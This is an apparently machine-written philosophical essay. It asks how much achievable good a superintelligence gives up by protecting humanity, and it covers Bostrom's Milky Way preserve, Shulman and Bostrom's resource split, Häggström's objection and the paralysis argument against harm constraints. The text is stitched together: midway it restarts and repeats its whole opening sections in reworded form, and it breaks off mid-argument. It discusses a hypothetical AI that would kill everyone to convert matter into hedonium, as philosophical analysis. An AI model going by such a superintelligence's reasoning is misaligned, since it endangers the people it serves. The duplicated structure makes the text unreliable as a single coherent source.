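# When protecting humanity could cost a superintelligence most of the achievable good

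## Why protecting humanity seemed to cost only a sliver

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every kind of thinking. If people build one, they will have to give it a goal, and a machine that aimed solely to do as much good as possible might endanger them. The matter and energy that keep humans alive could perhaps do far more good in another form, such as computers running enormous numbers of very happy minds. An AI that wanted only the best outcome would then have a moral reason to get rid of humans.

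A common answer is that the conflict between protecting humanity and doing the most good nearly vanishes at cosmic scale. The universe is so large, and people need so little of it, that humanity could keep a whole galaxy and leave almost everything else to the greater good. This is the sliver argument. In the simplest setting, the numbers strongly support it. But it depends on a few conditions, and where one of them fails, keeping humans safe can mean giving up most of the good a superintelligence could achieve.

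### Goals that point at morality

The best-known statement of the argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Chapter 13 is about what goal to build into a superintelligence. Programming in a favourite moral theory would be reckless, because nobody knows which theory is right. Bostrom cites a 2009 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, in which 25.9% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards deontology (the ethics of duties and prohibitions), 23.6% towards consequentialism (which judges acts by their results) and 18.2% towards virtue ethics. He therefore considers goals that describe the target indirectly and leave the machine, with its greater intelligence, to work out what fits the description.

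One such description is coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and were more like the people it wished to be. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), where he explains it with a man called Fred. Fred asks for box A because he thinks there is a diamond in it, but the diamond is in box B. Although Fred's decision is for A, his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for B, because he would choose B if he knew the facts. Similarly, if Fred intends to murder Steve out of a hatred that he would repudiate once it faded, his volition does not include the murder.

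For humanity as a whole, the machine would model people growing up together and influencing one another, and would act only where their wishes cohere. Coherence would depend on how strong and settled wishes are, as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might cancel a weak and confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to need much less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen. If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely, with the machine calling a programmer or shutting down.

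Bostrom's moral rightness proposal is to build a superintelligence that does whatever is morally right, regardless of human wishes, and to trust it to work out what is right. The attraction is that humanity's wishes might still be bad even after extrapolation, and a machine that tracked moral truth would not act on them. Nor would anyone have to decide in advance whether the wishes of embryos, the dead or digital minds count. If there is no moral truth, Bostrom suggests, the machine could fall back on coherent extrapolated volition or shut itself down. The drawback is that the morally right action might be terrible for humans, and the machine would take it anyway.

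The moral permissibility target is meant to be gentler. The machine does what humanity's extrapolated wishes favour among the morally permissible acts, and shuts itself down if the instruction turns out to be badly confused or if building the machine was itself wrong. How gentle this is depends on which moral theory is true. If morality consists of a few basic prohibitions, a great many acts are permissible and human wishes determine which one the machine takes, but if morality requires the best act, hardly any others are permissible.

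### One galaxy held back

To show how badly this could go, Bostrom supposes that hedonistic consequentialism is true and that the machine knows it. On this theory, an act is right, and also permissible, only if no other feasible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. In *Science AMA series*, an online question session about the book, Bostrom sketched what an AI with such a goal might do. It would turn matter into computronium (matter arranged to compute as well as possible) and use that to run euphoric digital minds. The result would be hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Simulating an existing human brain is not the most efficient way to make pleasure, so the AI would not need humans, and according to the book, everyone would probably die. People would lose more than the rest of an ordinary lifespan, because a friendly superintelligence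 could have given them far longer and richer lives.

The argument started with an example in which a superintelligence converts almost the entire accessible universe into hedonium but sets aside one small preserve, say the Milky Way, for humanity's needs. A hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure. In the Milky Way, humans and other animals could build civilisations that last for billions of years, and could in time develop into something beyond human. Bostrom calls the result a "nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)" at a much smaller sacrifice, and says he is inclined to choose it.

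As Bostrom sets up the example, the moral permissibility target could not deliver the preserve. Under hedonistic consequentialism, only the act with the best balance of pleasure over suffering is permissible. Converting everything would produce one galaxy's worth more pleasure than sparing the Milky Way, so sparing it is impermissible. A machine with this target consults humanity's extrapolated wishes only after ruling out impermissible acts, so it would not spare the Milky Way even if everyone who ever lived would, on full reflection, want it to.

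Bostrom accepts this, conceding that anyone who prefers the preserve lacks an "unconditional lexically dominant preference for acting morally permissibly", meaning a preference for acting within morality that takes priority over all others. He thinks preferring the preserve is still consistent with placing great weight on morality.

A harm constraint forbids harming people even when harm would bring about more good, so a machine that obeys one will spare humans whichever moral theory is true. The moral permissibility target protects humans only if the true theory contains such a constraint or is lax enough to permit second-best acts. (Strictly, as Bostrom notes, the protection depends on how the machine spreads its credence over moral theories.) If morality contains a harm constraint and little else, the moral permissibility target lets human wishes decide what happens to the distant galaxies,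 and humans may or may not want hedonium there. The Milky Way preserve instead keeps humans safe inside a fixed border and puts the resources outside it to the best available use. Somebody has to write that border in deliberately, knowing that on some moral theories it is a mistake.

### A bargain that both sides should like

Bostrom later made a more careful version of the argument with Carl Shulman, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020), that does not rely on hedonium. It concerns digital minds, which run on computers and may have moral claims of their own. Such minds might get far more well-being out of a given resource than people do. They could copy themselves in moments, live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and need neither housing nor medicine. In Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month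 could run ten digital minds for a year, and so support 120 times as much life. On a simple utilitarian view, once such minds exist, people ought to hand over everything to them and let humanity perish, unless humans are still useful for something.

Shulman and Bostrom then compare three policies. Policy A gives humans 100% of resources, policy B gives digital minds 100%, and policy C gives digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of well-being, likes B best and should rate C about 99.99% as good. Someone with ordinary human concerns likes A best and may well rate C at least 90% as good, because 0.01% of the wealth of a mature cosmic civilisation is still many orders of magnitude more than everything people own today. Human satisfaction levels off as resources grow but the utilitarian sum does not, so a tiny share gives humans nearly all they want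 and barely reduces the utilitarian sum.

Given that, they argue, it makes sense to agree beforehand to make C more likely and both A and B less likely. This hedges against being wrong about ethics and gives each party less reason to fight. They worry more about whether the deal would last once the digital minds vastly outnumber the people it protects.

Baum and Owe (2022) work out the same structure in more general terms in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*. They imagine a genie that can do anything physics allows and will grant one wish. Their candidate wish is to preserve Earth and its vicinity for humans and other Earth life, and to optimise the rest of the accessible cosmos for moral value. They leave open where the border runs, what counts as value beyond it, and what people do inside it. They trace the theme to science fiction, including Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), in which Earth goes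 to biological and enhanced humans while software minds live on hardware across the Solar System. They also read Bostrom as advocating the Milky Way preserve, which is a bit stronger than his wording in *Superintelligence*.

Baum and Owe accept that if moral value ought to be as great as possible, and optimising Earth would add some, then preserving Earth is suboptimal. They still favour the compromise, though they say they cannot definitively reject the other view. They favour it mostly because the universe is so large that even a preserve the size of the Milky Way would leave almost all of the accessible cosmos to the optimisers.

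### Putting a number on the loss

"Almost all" needs a definition. The fractional loss, L, is the share of the best achievable value that goes missing because humanity is protected:

L = (best value − value with humanity protected) / (best value − value of an empty universe)

The empty universe serves as the zero point. Scales of value, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, have an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, but neither choice affects L. A constant added to every value in the formula cancels in both subtractions, and a positive number multiplying every value cancels in the division. L is 0 when protection loses no value, 1 when the protected universe is exactly as good as an empty one, and above 1 when it is worse than an empty one.

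Measuring futures against the best one available is now fairly common in this literature. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) treats human extinction as a future of roughly zero value and scores other futures as a percentage of the best feasible one. With Fin Moorhouse, he calls a future "mostly great" if it reaches at least 50%. On this measure, a world without war or poverty, full of contented people, could score only a few percent if the best feasible future is vast enough. So a future with a large L need not look like a disaster to the people living in it.

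In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that about 20 billion of the roughly 400 billion galaxies now observable are still within reach. He calls this reachable region the affectable universe. The other galaxies are already too far away for anything leaving Earth to catch, even at the speed of light, because the expansion of space is accelerating. Ord's figure is a better estimate of the number of galaxies at stake than Bostrom's hundred billion.

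Let each galaxy yield an amount of value v when it goes to its best use, and let the human galaxy yield h. An empty universe is worth zero. With N galaxies, the best achievable value is Nv, and the value with one galaxy protected is (N − 1)v + h. The formula then reduces to

L = (1 − h/v) / N

If the human galaxy is worth nothing to an impartial judge, h is 0 and L is 1/N, or one in 20 billion. If humans make their galaxy half as valuable as a galaxy of hedonium (a made-up proportion), L falls to one in 40 billion.

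L stays very small across a wide range of astronomical estimates. Ord points out that 20 billion galaxies is an upper bound, because spacecraft will travel more slowly than light and the reachable volume shrinks with the cube of their speed. At half the speed of light they could reach an eighth as many galaxies, which makes L four parts in ten billion. At a tenth of light speed they could reach a thousandth as many, about 20 million, and L is still only five parts in 100 million. L is also very small if we count stars instead of galaxies, to allow for the Milky Way being larger than most. Baum and Owe cite an estimate of 100 billion to a trillion stars in the Milky Way, and Ord gives between 10^21 and 10^23 for the affectable universe. Even the highest estimate for the Milky Way is only one billionth of the lowest estimate for the affectable universe.

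The 99.99% split in policy C gives humans far more than Bostrom's preserve does. Their 0.01% of 20 billion galaxies is two million, and L is at most one in 10,000. Humanity would have to keep ten billion galaxies for half of all achievable value to be lost this way.

### Is a sliver of something vast still small?

Soon after the book appeared, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström disputed the claim that choosing the preserve is consistent with placing great weight on morality. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), he imagined Bostrom finishing the programming and having to choose between hedonium everywhere and hedonium everywhere but the Milky Way. The choice affects only the Milky Way, so the other galaxies are irrelevant to it. Within the Milky Way, the preserve might mean 10^24 beings thriving for trillions of years instead of 10^45 beings who are happier still. Häggström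 invented these numbers, which differ by a factor of 10^21, to illustrate the scale. On these terms, the preserve would be a moral wrong many orders of magnitude worse than everything people have ever done on Earth. Calling it small "in fractional terms" would be like excusing a murder because seven billion other people remain alive.

Häggström shares the intuitive preference for the preserve, but he objects to the description. He says he doesn't know what he would do and admits that he might be swayed by the fraction too.

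The best-known reply came a few months later in a weekly reading group on *Superintelligence* at the web forum LessWrong, where KatjaGrace (2015), in *Superintelligence 24*, had quoted the objection for discussion. A commenter, diegocaleiro, was "mildly shocked" that a species could be considered monstrous for asking to keep one small galaxy after it had miraculously built a superintelligence without killing itself, taught it to understand morality, and filled more than 99.9% of the universe with more good than anyone had ever imagined. The commenter also argued that humanity might be wrong about the whole project, that the universe might be infinite, in which case adding a finite amount of good changes nothing, and that people may be more likely to build the machine correctly if they can count on having a place in the future it makes.

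The appeal to infinity is the weakest of these. Another commenter, LawrenceC, asked whether by that reasoning any finite act would stop mattering, and diegocaleiro answered that it would if the universe is infinite and value simply adds up. But that would remove the reason to fill the other 20 billion galaxies as well as this one, so it can't be a reason to keep the preserve in particular.

Another possible reply is that the murder analogy fails because a murder victim exists, whereas the 10^45 beings will exist only if someone decides to make them. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the view that morality concerns making people happy and not "making happy people", which they trace to a slogan of the philosopher Jan Narveson. On a strict version of this view, leaving the hedonium unmade wrongs nobody. Shulman and Bostrom also note that the strict version implies there is no moral reason to spare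 future generations from climate change, which most people won't accept. In any case, a hedonistic consequentialist can't give this reply, and Häggström was assuming, for the sake of argument, that hedonistic consequentialism is true.

On that supposition, and with both outcomes guaranteed, I think the objection has to stand.

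## Why protecting humanity seemed to cost only a sliver

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every kind of thinking. If people build one, they will have to give it a goal, and the goal of doing as much good as possible might be dangerous for them. The matter and energy that keep humans alive could perhaps do far more good in another form, such as computers running enormous numbers of very happy minds. An AI that aimed only for the best outcome would then have a moral reason to eliminate humans.

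A common answer is that this conflict nearly vanishes at cosmic scale. The universe is so large, and people need so little of it, that humanity could keep a whole galaxy and leave practically everything else to the greater good. In the simplest setting, the numbers overwhelmingly support this "sliver argument". But it depends on a few conditions, and if one of them fails, keeping humans safe can mean giving up most of the good a superintelligence could achieve.

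### Goals that point at morality

The best-known statement of the argument is in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Chapter 13 discusses what goal to give such a machine. Programming it with one moral theory would be reckless, because nobody knows which theory is right. In a 2009 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, which Bostrom cites, 25.9% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards deontology (the ethics of duties and prohibitions), 23.6% towards consequentialism (which judges acts by their results) and 18.2% towards virtue ethics. Bostrom therefore considers goals that are specified indirectly, leaving the machine to use its greater intelligence to work out what they require.

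One such description is coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and were more the people it wished to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), using the example of a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's volition is for B even though he decided on A, because he would choose B if he knew the facts. Similarly, if Fred means to murder Steve out of a hatred that he would repudiate once it faded, his volition does not include the murder.

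For humanity as a whole, the machine would model people growing up together and influencing one another, and would act only where their wishes cohere. This would depend on more than how many people held a wish, so a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might cancel a weak and confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to need much less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen. If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should fail visibly and safely by calling a programmer or shutting down.

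Bostrom's moral rightness proposal is to build a superintelligence that does whatever is morally right, regardless of what humans want, and to trust it to work out what that is. Humanity's wishes might be bad even after extrapolation, and this superintelligence would not follow them if they were. Nobody would have to decide in advance whose wishes count, including whether to count those of embryos, the dead or digital minds. If there is no moral truth, Bostrom suggests, the superintelligence could follow coherent extrapolated volition instead or shut itself down. The drawback is that the morally right action might be terrible for humans, and the superintelligence would take it anyway.

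The moral permissibility target is a gentler variant. Under it, the machine does whichever morally permissible act humanity's extrapolated wishes favour, and it shuts itself down if the instruction turns out to be badly confused or if building the machine was wrong. How gentle this is depends on which moral theory is true. If morality consists of a few basic prohibitions, it permits a great many acts, and the machine can choose among them according to human wishes. But if morality demands the best act, it permits hardly any.

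### One galaxy held back

To show how badly this could go, Bostrom supposes that hedonistic consequentialism is true and that the machine knows it. On this theory, an act is right or permissible only if no other feasible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. In *Science AMA series*, an online question session about the book, Bostrom sketched what an AI with such a goal might do. It would turn matter into computronium (matter arranged to compute as well as possible) and use that to run digital minds in states of euphoria. Matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible is called hedonium. Simulating existing human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so, according to the book, everyone would probably die. They would lose more than the rest of an ordinary lifespan, because a friendly superintelligence could have given them far longer and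 richer lives.

In the example that later writers argue over, Bostrom supposes that the machine converts almost the entire accessible universe into hedonium but sets aside a small preserve, say the Milky Way, for humanity's needs. A hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure. In the remaining one, humans and other animals could build civilisations that last for billions of years, and could in time develop into something beyond human. Bostrom calls the result a "nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)" at a much smaller sacrifice, and says he is inclined to choose it.

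In Bostrom's example, the moral permissibility target could not deliver the preserve. Hedonistic consequentialism permits only the act with the best balance of pleasure over suffering. Converting everything yields one galaxy's worth more pleasure than converting everything except the Milky Way, so sparing the Milky Way is impermissible. A machine with the moral permissibility target consults humanity's extrapolated wishes only after it has ruled out the impermissible acts, so it would reject the preserve even if every living human would want it on full reflection.

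Bostrom concedes that anyone who prefers the preserve lacks an "unconditional lexically dominant preference for acting morally permissibly", meaning a preference for acting permissibly that always takes priority over every other preference. He thinks preferring the preserve is still consistent with placing great weight on morality.

A harm constraint forbids harming people even when harm would bring about more good, so a machine that obeys one will spare humans whichever moral theory is true. The moral permissibility target protects humans only if the true theory contains such a constraint or permits acts that are less than the best. (Strictly, as Bostrom notes, the outcome depends on how the machine spreads its credence over moral theories.) If morality contains a harm constraint and little else, the moral permissibility target also leaves distant galaxies to be used as humans wish, and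 they may or may not want hedonium there. The Milky Way preserve instead keeps humans safe inside a border and puts resources outside it to the best available use. Someone has to write that border in deliberately, knowing that it is a mistake on some moral theories.

### A bargain that both sides should like

Bostrom later made a more careful version of the argument with Carl Shulman, one that does not rely on hedonium. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses minds that run on computers and may have moral claims of their own. Such minds might get far more well-being than people do from the same resources. They could copy themselves quickly, live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and do without housing or medicine. In the paper's hypothetical, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, providing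 120 times as much life. On a simple utilitarian view, once such minds exist, people ought to hand over everything and let humanity perish, unless humans are still useful for something.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives humans 100% of resources, policy B gives digital minds 100%, and policy C gives digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of well-being, likes B best and should rate C about 99.99% as good. Someone with ordinary human concerns likes A best and may well rate C at least 90% as good, because 0.01% of the wealth of a mature cosmic civilisation is still many orders of magnitude more than everything people own today. The compromise works because human satisfaction levels off as resources grow, while the utilitarian sum keeps rising.

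Given that, they argue that it makes sense to agree beforehand to make C more likely at the expense of both A and B. This agreement hedges against being wrong about ethics and gives each party less reason to fight. They worry more about whether it would last once the digital minds vastly outnumber the people it protects.

Seth Baum and Andrea Owe (2022) work out the same structure in more general terms in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*. They imagine a genie that can do anything physics allows and will grant one wish. Their candidate wish is to preserve Earth and its vicinity for humans and other Earth life, and to optimise the rest of the accessible cosmos for moral value. They leave open where the border runs, what counts as value beyond it, and what people do inside it. They trace the theme to science fiction, including Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), in which Earth goes to biological and enhanced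 humans while software minds live on hardware across the Solar System. They also read Bostrom as advocating the Milky Way preserve, though his wording in *Superintelligence* is a bit weaker.

Baum and Owe grant the logic of one objection to their compromise. If moral value ought to be as great as possible, and optimising Earth would add some, then preserving Earth is suboptimal. They still favour the compromise, but say they cannot definitively reject the other view. Much of the compromise's appeal for them comes from the size of the universe, since even a preserve as large as the Milky Way would leave almost all of the accessible cosmos to the optimisers.

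### Putting a number on the loss

"Almost all" needs a definition. The fractional loss, L, is the share of the best achievable value that goes missing as a result of protecting humanity:

L = (best value − value with humanity protected) / (best value − value of an empty universe)

The formula uses the empty universe as its zero point because scales of value, like everyday temperature scales, have an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, so one person's score of 50 could be another's 500. Neither choice affects L. A constant added to every value cancels in both subtractions, and a positive number that multiplies every value cancels in the division. L is 0 when protecting humanity loses no value, 1 when the protected universe is only as good as an empty one, and above 1 when it is worse than an empty one.

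In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill measures futures in much the same way. He gives human extinction a value of roughly zero and scores other futures as a percentage of the best feasible one. With Fin Moorhouse, he calls a future "mostly-great" if it reaches at least 50%. A world without war or poverty, full of contented people, could score only a few percent if the best feasible future is vast enough. So a future with a large L need not look like a disaster to the people living in it.

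Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so most of the galaxies visible today are already too far away for anything leaving Earth to reach, even at the speed of light. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the part still within reach the affectable universe, and estimates that it holds about 20 billion galaxies, out of some 400 billion in the observable universe. This is a better figure for the number of galaxies at stake than Bostrom's hundred billion.

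Let each galaxy yield an amount of value v when it goes to its best use, and let the human galaxy yield h. An empty universe is worth zero. With N galaxies, the best achievable value is Nv, and the value with one galaxy protected is (N − 1)v + h. The formula then reduces to

L = (1 − h/v) / N

If the human galaxy is worth nothing to an impartial judge, h is 0 and L is 1/N, or one in 20 billion. If humans make their galaxy half as valuable as a galaxy of hedonium (a made-up proportion), L falls to one in 40 billion.

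L stays tiny even under less favourable assumptions. Ord points out that spacecraft will travel more slowly than light, and that the volume they can reach shrinks with the cube of their speed. At half the speed of light they could reach an eighth as many galaxies, which puts L at four parts in ten billion. At a tenth of light speed they could reach a thousandth as many, about 20 million, and L is still only five parts in 100 million. Galaxies vary greatly in size, but counting stars instead also gives a tiny fraction. Baum and Owe cite an estimate of 100 billion to a trillion stars in the Milky Way, and Ord gives between 10^21 and 10^23 for the affectable universe. Using the highest figure for the Milky Way and the lowest for the affectable universe, the Milky Way has one billionth of the stars.

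The 99.99% split in policy C is far more generous to humans than Bostrom's preserve. It leaves them 0.01% of 20 billion galaxies, or two million, and L is at most one in 10,000. This route would lose half of all achievable value only if humanity kept ten billion galaxies.

### Is a sliver of something vast still small?

Soon after the book appeared, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström disputed its claim that choosing the preserve is consistent with placing great weight on morality. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), he imagines Bostrom finishing the programming and choosing between hedonium everywhere and hedonium everywhere except the Milky Way. The choice affects only the Milky Way, so what happens in other galaxies is irrelevant to it. Within the Milky Way, the preserve might mean 10^24 beings thriving for trillions of years instead of 10^45 beings who are happier still.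 Häggström made up these numbers, which differ by a factor of 10^21, to illustrate the scale of the loss. On these terms, choosing the preserve would be a moral wrong many orders of magnitude worse than any that people have committed on Earth. Calling the loss small "in fractional terms" might be as misguided as excusing a murder because seven billion other people remain alive.

Häggström shares the intuitive preference for the preserve. He says he doesn't know what he would do, and that he too might be swayed by how small the fraction is, but he objects to calling the choice of the preserve a way of taking morality seriously.

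A reply came a few months later in a LessWrong reading group on *Superintelligence*, where KatjaGrace (2015), in *Superintelligence 24*, had quoted the objection for discussion. A commenter writing as diegocaleiro was "mildly shocked" by the idea that humanity would be monstrous for asking to keep one small galaxy after it had miraculously built a superintelligence without killing itself, taught it to understand morality, and filled more than 99.9% of the universe with more good than anyone had ever imagined. The commenter argued that humanity might be wrong about the whole project, and that the universe might be infinite, in which case adding a finite amount of good changes nothing. The commenter also argued that people may be more likely to build the superintelligence correctly if they can count on having a place in the future it makes.

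The appeal to infinity is the weakest of these. Another commenter, LawrenceC, asked whether by that reasoning no finite act would matter, and diegocaleiro answered that this follows if the universe is infinite and value simply adds up. But then there would be no reason to fill the other 20 billion galaxies or this one, so it can't be a reason to keep the preserve in particular.

One could also object that the murder analogy fails because a murder victim exists, whereas the 10^45 beings will exist only if someone decides to make them. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the view, which they link to a slogan of the philosopher Jan Narveson, that morality concerns making people happy and not "making happy people". On a strict version of this view, leaving the hedonium unmade wrongs nobody. They also note that the strict version implies there is no moral reason to spare future generations from climate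 change, which most people won't accept. In any case, a hedonistic consequentialist can't raise this objection, and Häggström was arguing on the supposition that hedonistic consequentialism is true.

If value simply adds up and both outcomes are guaranteed, the objection holds, because the size of a loss does not depend on how much other value exists.

The small size of the fraction matters most when the outcome is uncertain, as in diegocaleiro's last argument. Suppose that a project to create hedonium everywhere succeeds with probability p, that a project that leaves a preserve for humans succeeds with probability q, and that failure is worth nothing either way. If L is the fraction of value lost to the preserve, the second project has the higher expected value whenever q(1 − L) is greater than p. With L at five parts in 100 billion, q has to exceed p by only about one part in 20 billion.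 The real gap is surely far wider, because people would fight a machine that would kill them, and many would help to build one that wouldn't. Bostrom makes the related point in the chapter that if the morally best plan has no chance because it demands too much, it may be better, even from a purely moral point of view, to promote one that is nearly ideal. This consideration doesn't arise in Häggström's thought experiment, where Bostrom is alone at the keyboard and has nobody to persuade.

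### What the arithmetic takes for granted

So even someone who cares only about the total has good reason to accept the preserve, as long as L is tiny. The calculation that found L to be tiny rests on six assumptions.

1. Value adds up in proportion to resources. This is the linear view, on which twice as many well-used galaxies hold twice the value. On a bounded view, total positive value cannot exceed some ceiling, and if the bad has no matching ceiling, one galaxy can weigh much more than its share.

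2. The limit applies only inside the protected region. Past the border, the superintelligence may do whatever is best. A prohibition that travelled with the machine would have a very different price.

3. The human claim stays fixed. Humanity takes one galaxy and never asks for a second, however many descendants it has.

4. Human lives are not net negative. The calculation put h at zero in the worst case, though Häggström wonders in a footnote whether the balance of pleasure over suffering might come out below zero for every sentient being.

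5. The go-ahead comes quickly. Twenty billion galaxies is the figure for something that leaves now, and the affectable universe shrinks while anyone waits for permission.

6. The rest of the cosmos goes to its best use. Giving up one galaxy is cheap only if the others become something worthwhile. MacAskill expects a future in which humanity survives to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one, and whatever part of that shortfall comes from the way people protect themselves belongs in L.

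## A ban on harm that applies to every act

The Milky Way preserve gives up little of the achievable good because it limits the machine only within one galaxy. A ban on ever harming anyone, though it sounds safer, covers everything the machine does, wherever it acts and however long the effects take to arrive. On some readings of the ban, the machine may do almost nothing, so the other galaxies stay empty and the fraction lost rises from one in 20 billion to nearly one.

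This can happen because of effects nobody can foresee, or because of tiny foreseeable risks that a careful agent has to add up. The best-known argument about unforeseeable effects concerns trips to the supermarket.

### Why a scrupulous person might stay in bed

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that, under ordinary moral constraints, someone who takes the distant effects of their actions seriously should do as little as possible. They don't recommend this, but treat it as a sign that some part of the usual set of constraints must be given up.

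The package starts with the doctrine of doing and allowing, on which the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against letting an equal harm happen. For example, it's worse to knock a man into a lake, where he drowns, than to fail to pull out a man who fell in by himself. In a case by the philosopher Philippa Foot, you are racing down a narrow track in a jeep to save five people from the tide, and someone on the track can't get out of your way in time. Most people think you must not drive on. The doctrine doesn't quite explain this verdict, because driving on would do good as well as harm, by rescuing the five. Following Shelly Kagan, MacAskill and Mogensen therefore add a harm-benefit asymmetry, on which the reasons against harming someone are stronger than the reasons for giving someone else an equally large benefit.

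They find no matching difference between giving a benefit and allowing one. If you could use the only vial of a drug to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five, you should clearly let the other person use it. It would be odd to refuse because you would be the one saving the single person.

A drive to the shop briefly delays other cars. Some of those drivers will conceive a child that day, and a few milliseconds can decide which of about 200 million sperm reaches the egg. MacAskill and Mogensen grant that a single trip may not change any conception, but each trip has a significant chance of doing so. Any new person then affects other conceptions, so the changes spread. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and three accidents in 1,000 involve a death, so about one new driver in a hundred will be in a fatal crash. Other fatal crashes won't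 happen, because the drivers who would have caused them will never exist. Given enough time, the deaths caused and the deaths averted could both run into the thousands or even millions, and nobody has any reason to expect either number to be larger.

MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to shaking a sealed box that holds a pair of enchanted dice, the Dice of Fortuna. Whoever shakes the box gains a dollar. A roll below the average saves a life, and a roll at or above the average kills someone. Anyone who accepts the asymmetries should leave the box alone, because neither the chance of saving a life nor the dollar makes up for the chance of killing someone. Driving to the supermarket is much the same gamble, with groceries in place of the dollar.

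A small model with made-up weights shows how the premises combine. Suppose a harm you do counts as −k, with k greater than 1, a harm you allow counts as −1, and a benefit counts as +1 whether you bring it about or allow it. Suppose also that the unforeseeable future holds n harms and n equal benefits whatever you choose. If you stay at home, you merely allow them all, and the total is n − n = 0. If you go out, you do them all, and the total is n − kn = −(k − 1)n. Going out is therefore right only if its foreseeable benefits exceed (k − 1)n, and because n keeps growing for as long as civilisation lasts, hardly any act meets that condition. Even saving a child's life fails, since the rescuer is then responsible for whatever the child and the child's descendants go on to do. The vial of medicine matters because the argument would fail if a benefit you brought about counted as +k, since going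 out would then also total 0.

The argument even rules out moving into a bomb shelter in Utah to avoid disturbing the outside world, because buying the shelter, driving there and stocking it would disturb it.

### The same argument with 20 billion galaxies

A shopper changes which people exist on one planet, but a superintelligence that spreads through the affectable universe decides whether anyone exists in most of it. Every injury that the minds that later exist there do to one another traces back to its launch.

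The calculation is slightly different here because nobody lives in the distant galaxies if the machine stays at home, so staying scores 0. If the machine settles them and they come to hold G benefits and H harms, settling scores G − kH. If G is ten times H, settling is worthwhile when k is 5 but not when k is 20. An absolute ban makes k infinite, so one expected injury anywhere in 20 billion galaxies outweighs all the good in them, and the machine must not launch anything. At most one galaxy then produces any good, so L is at least 1 − 1/(20 billion).

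Protecting only humans, so that injuries to distant minds don't count, doesn't help much by itself. Building and launching the probes would still change prices, jobs and daily schedules on Earth, as well as which children people have, and so would cause the same unforeseeable crashes.

### Narrowing what counts as harming

Most replies try to keep the constraint but exclude distant effects from it. For a superintelligence, the narrower constraint must also still protect people.

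James Lenman holds that effects which even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee don't affect whether an act is permissible. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "foresee" means. If it means knowing for certain, his view permits reckless endangerment. If it means that the chance is above some cut-off, the cut-off has to fall as the stakes rise. Someone about to press a button whose chance of killing one person is just below the cut-off ought to reconsider on learning that it would kill a million people instead, with the same chance. For a machine whose mistakes could kill everyone, the cut-off would have to be very low.

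MacAskill and Mogensen use two examples to argue that an agent can still be responsible for harm that passes through other people's free choices or a long, tangled chain of causes. In the first, an arms trader sells weapons to a murderous dictator. The dictator's soldiers do the killing and a rival would have made the sale anyway, yet the trader should still refuse. In the second, a conjuror's box contains millions of unknown mechanisms, set off by a button. If pressing the button kills someone in the front row, whoever pressed it killed her, however complicated the mechanisms are. A superintelligence that sent out settlers and disowned what they did would be in much the same position as the arms trader.

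The non-identity problem offers a subtler way out. On one common account, an act harms someone only if they would have been better off without it. Most people in the far future will owe their existence to whatever we do now, so on this account we can hardly harm them. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that many deontologists reject the account. They add that the victims they have in mind would have existed anyway, such as a pedestrian hit by a driver who exists only because of the act, and that it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by an act owed their existence to it. That is a very small part of a project that lasts billions of years, so the non-identity reply looks stronger here than it does for shoppers. But the machine keeps acting, and people already alive at the time of each new act exist whatever it does next, so each act could harm such people for centuries.

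Chappell (2021), in *The Paralysis of Deontology*, discusses David O'Brien's suggestion that the constraint should cover only harms that someone intends or uses as a means, following the doctrine of double effect. Shoppers could then go out, because they don't intend any crashes. Chappell guesses that most deontologists want a broader constraint, because the walker's death on the narrow track is also a side effect. He thinks intuitions about harm mostly depend on how vivid the victim is, which would explain why constraints about unknown victims in the far future sound absurd. It would also weaken the case for constraints in general. The double-effect version would not protect humanity. A machine that took the Earth apart for its matter wouldn't need anybody to die, so the deaths would be a side effect, and a hedonistic machine would judge that the benefits far outweighed them.

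### Prospects before the act

A better reply looks at each person's prospects before anyone acts. Nobody can name a person whom a trip to the shop is more likely to harm than to help, and the shopper gains, so the trip is at least as good for everyone in expectation as staying at home. On this view, nobody could reasonably object to it. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with a case adapted from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose on-board AI won't let it stop for a pedestrian when stopping would lead to more deaths among the patients. Everyone in town might be safer with it, but MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong for the town to run it, for the same reason that the jeep driver must stop.

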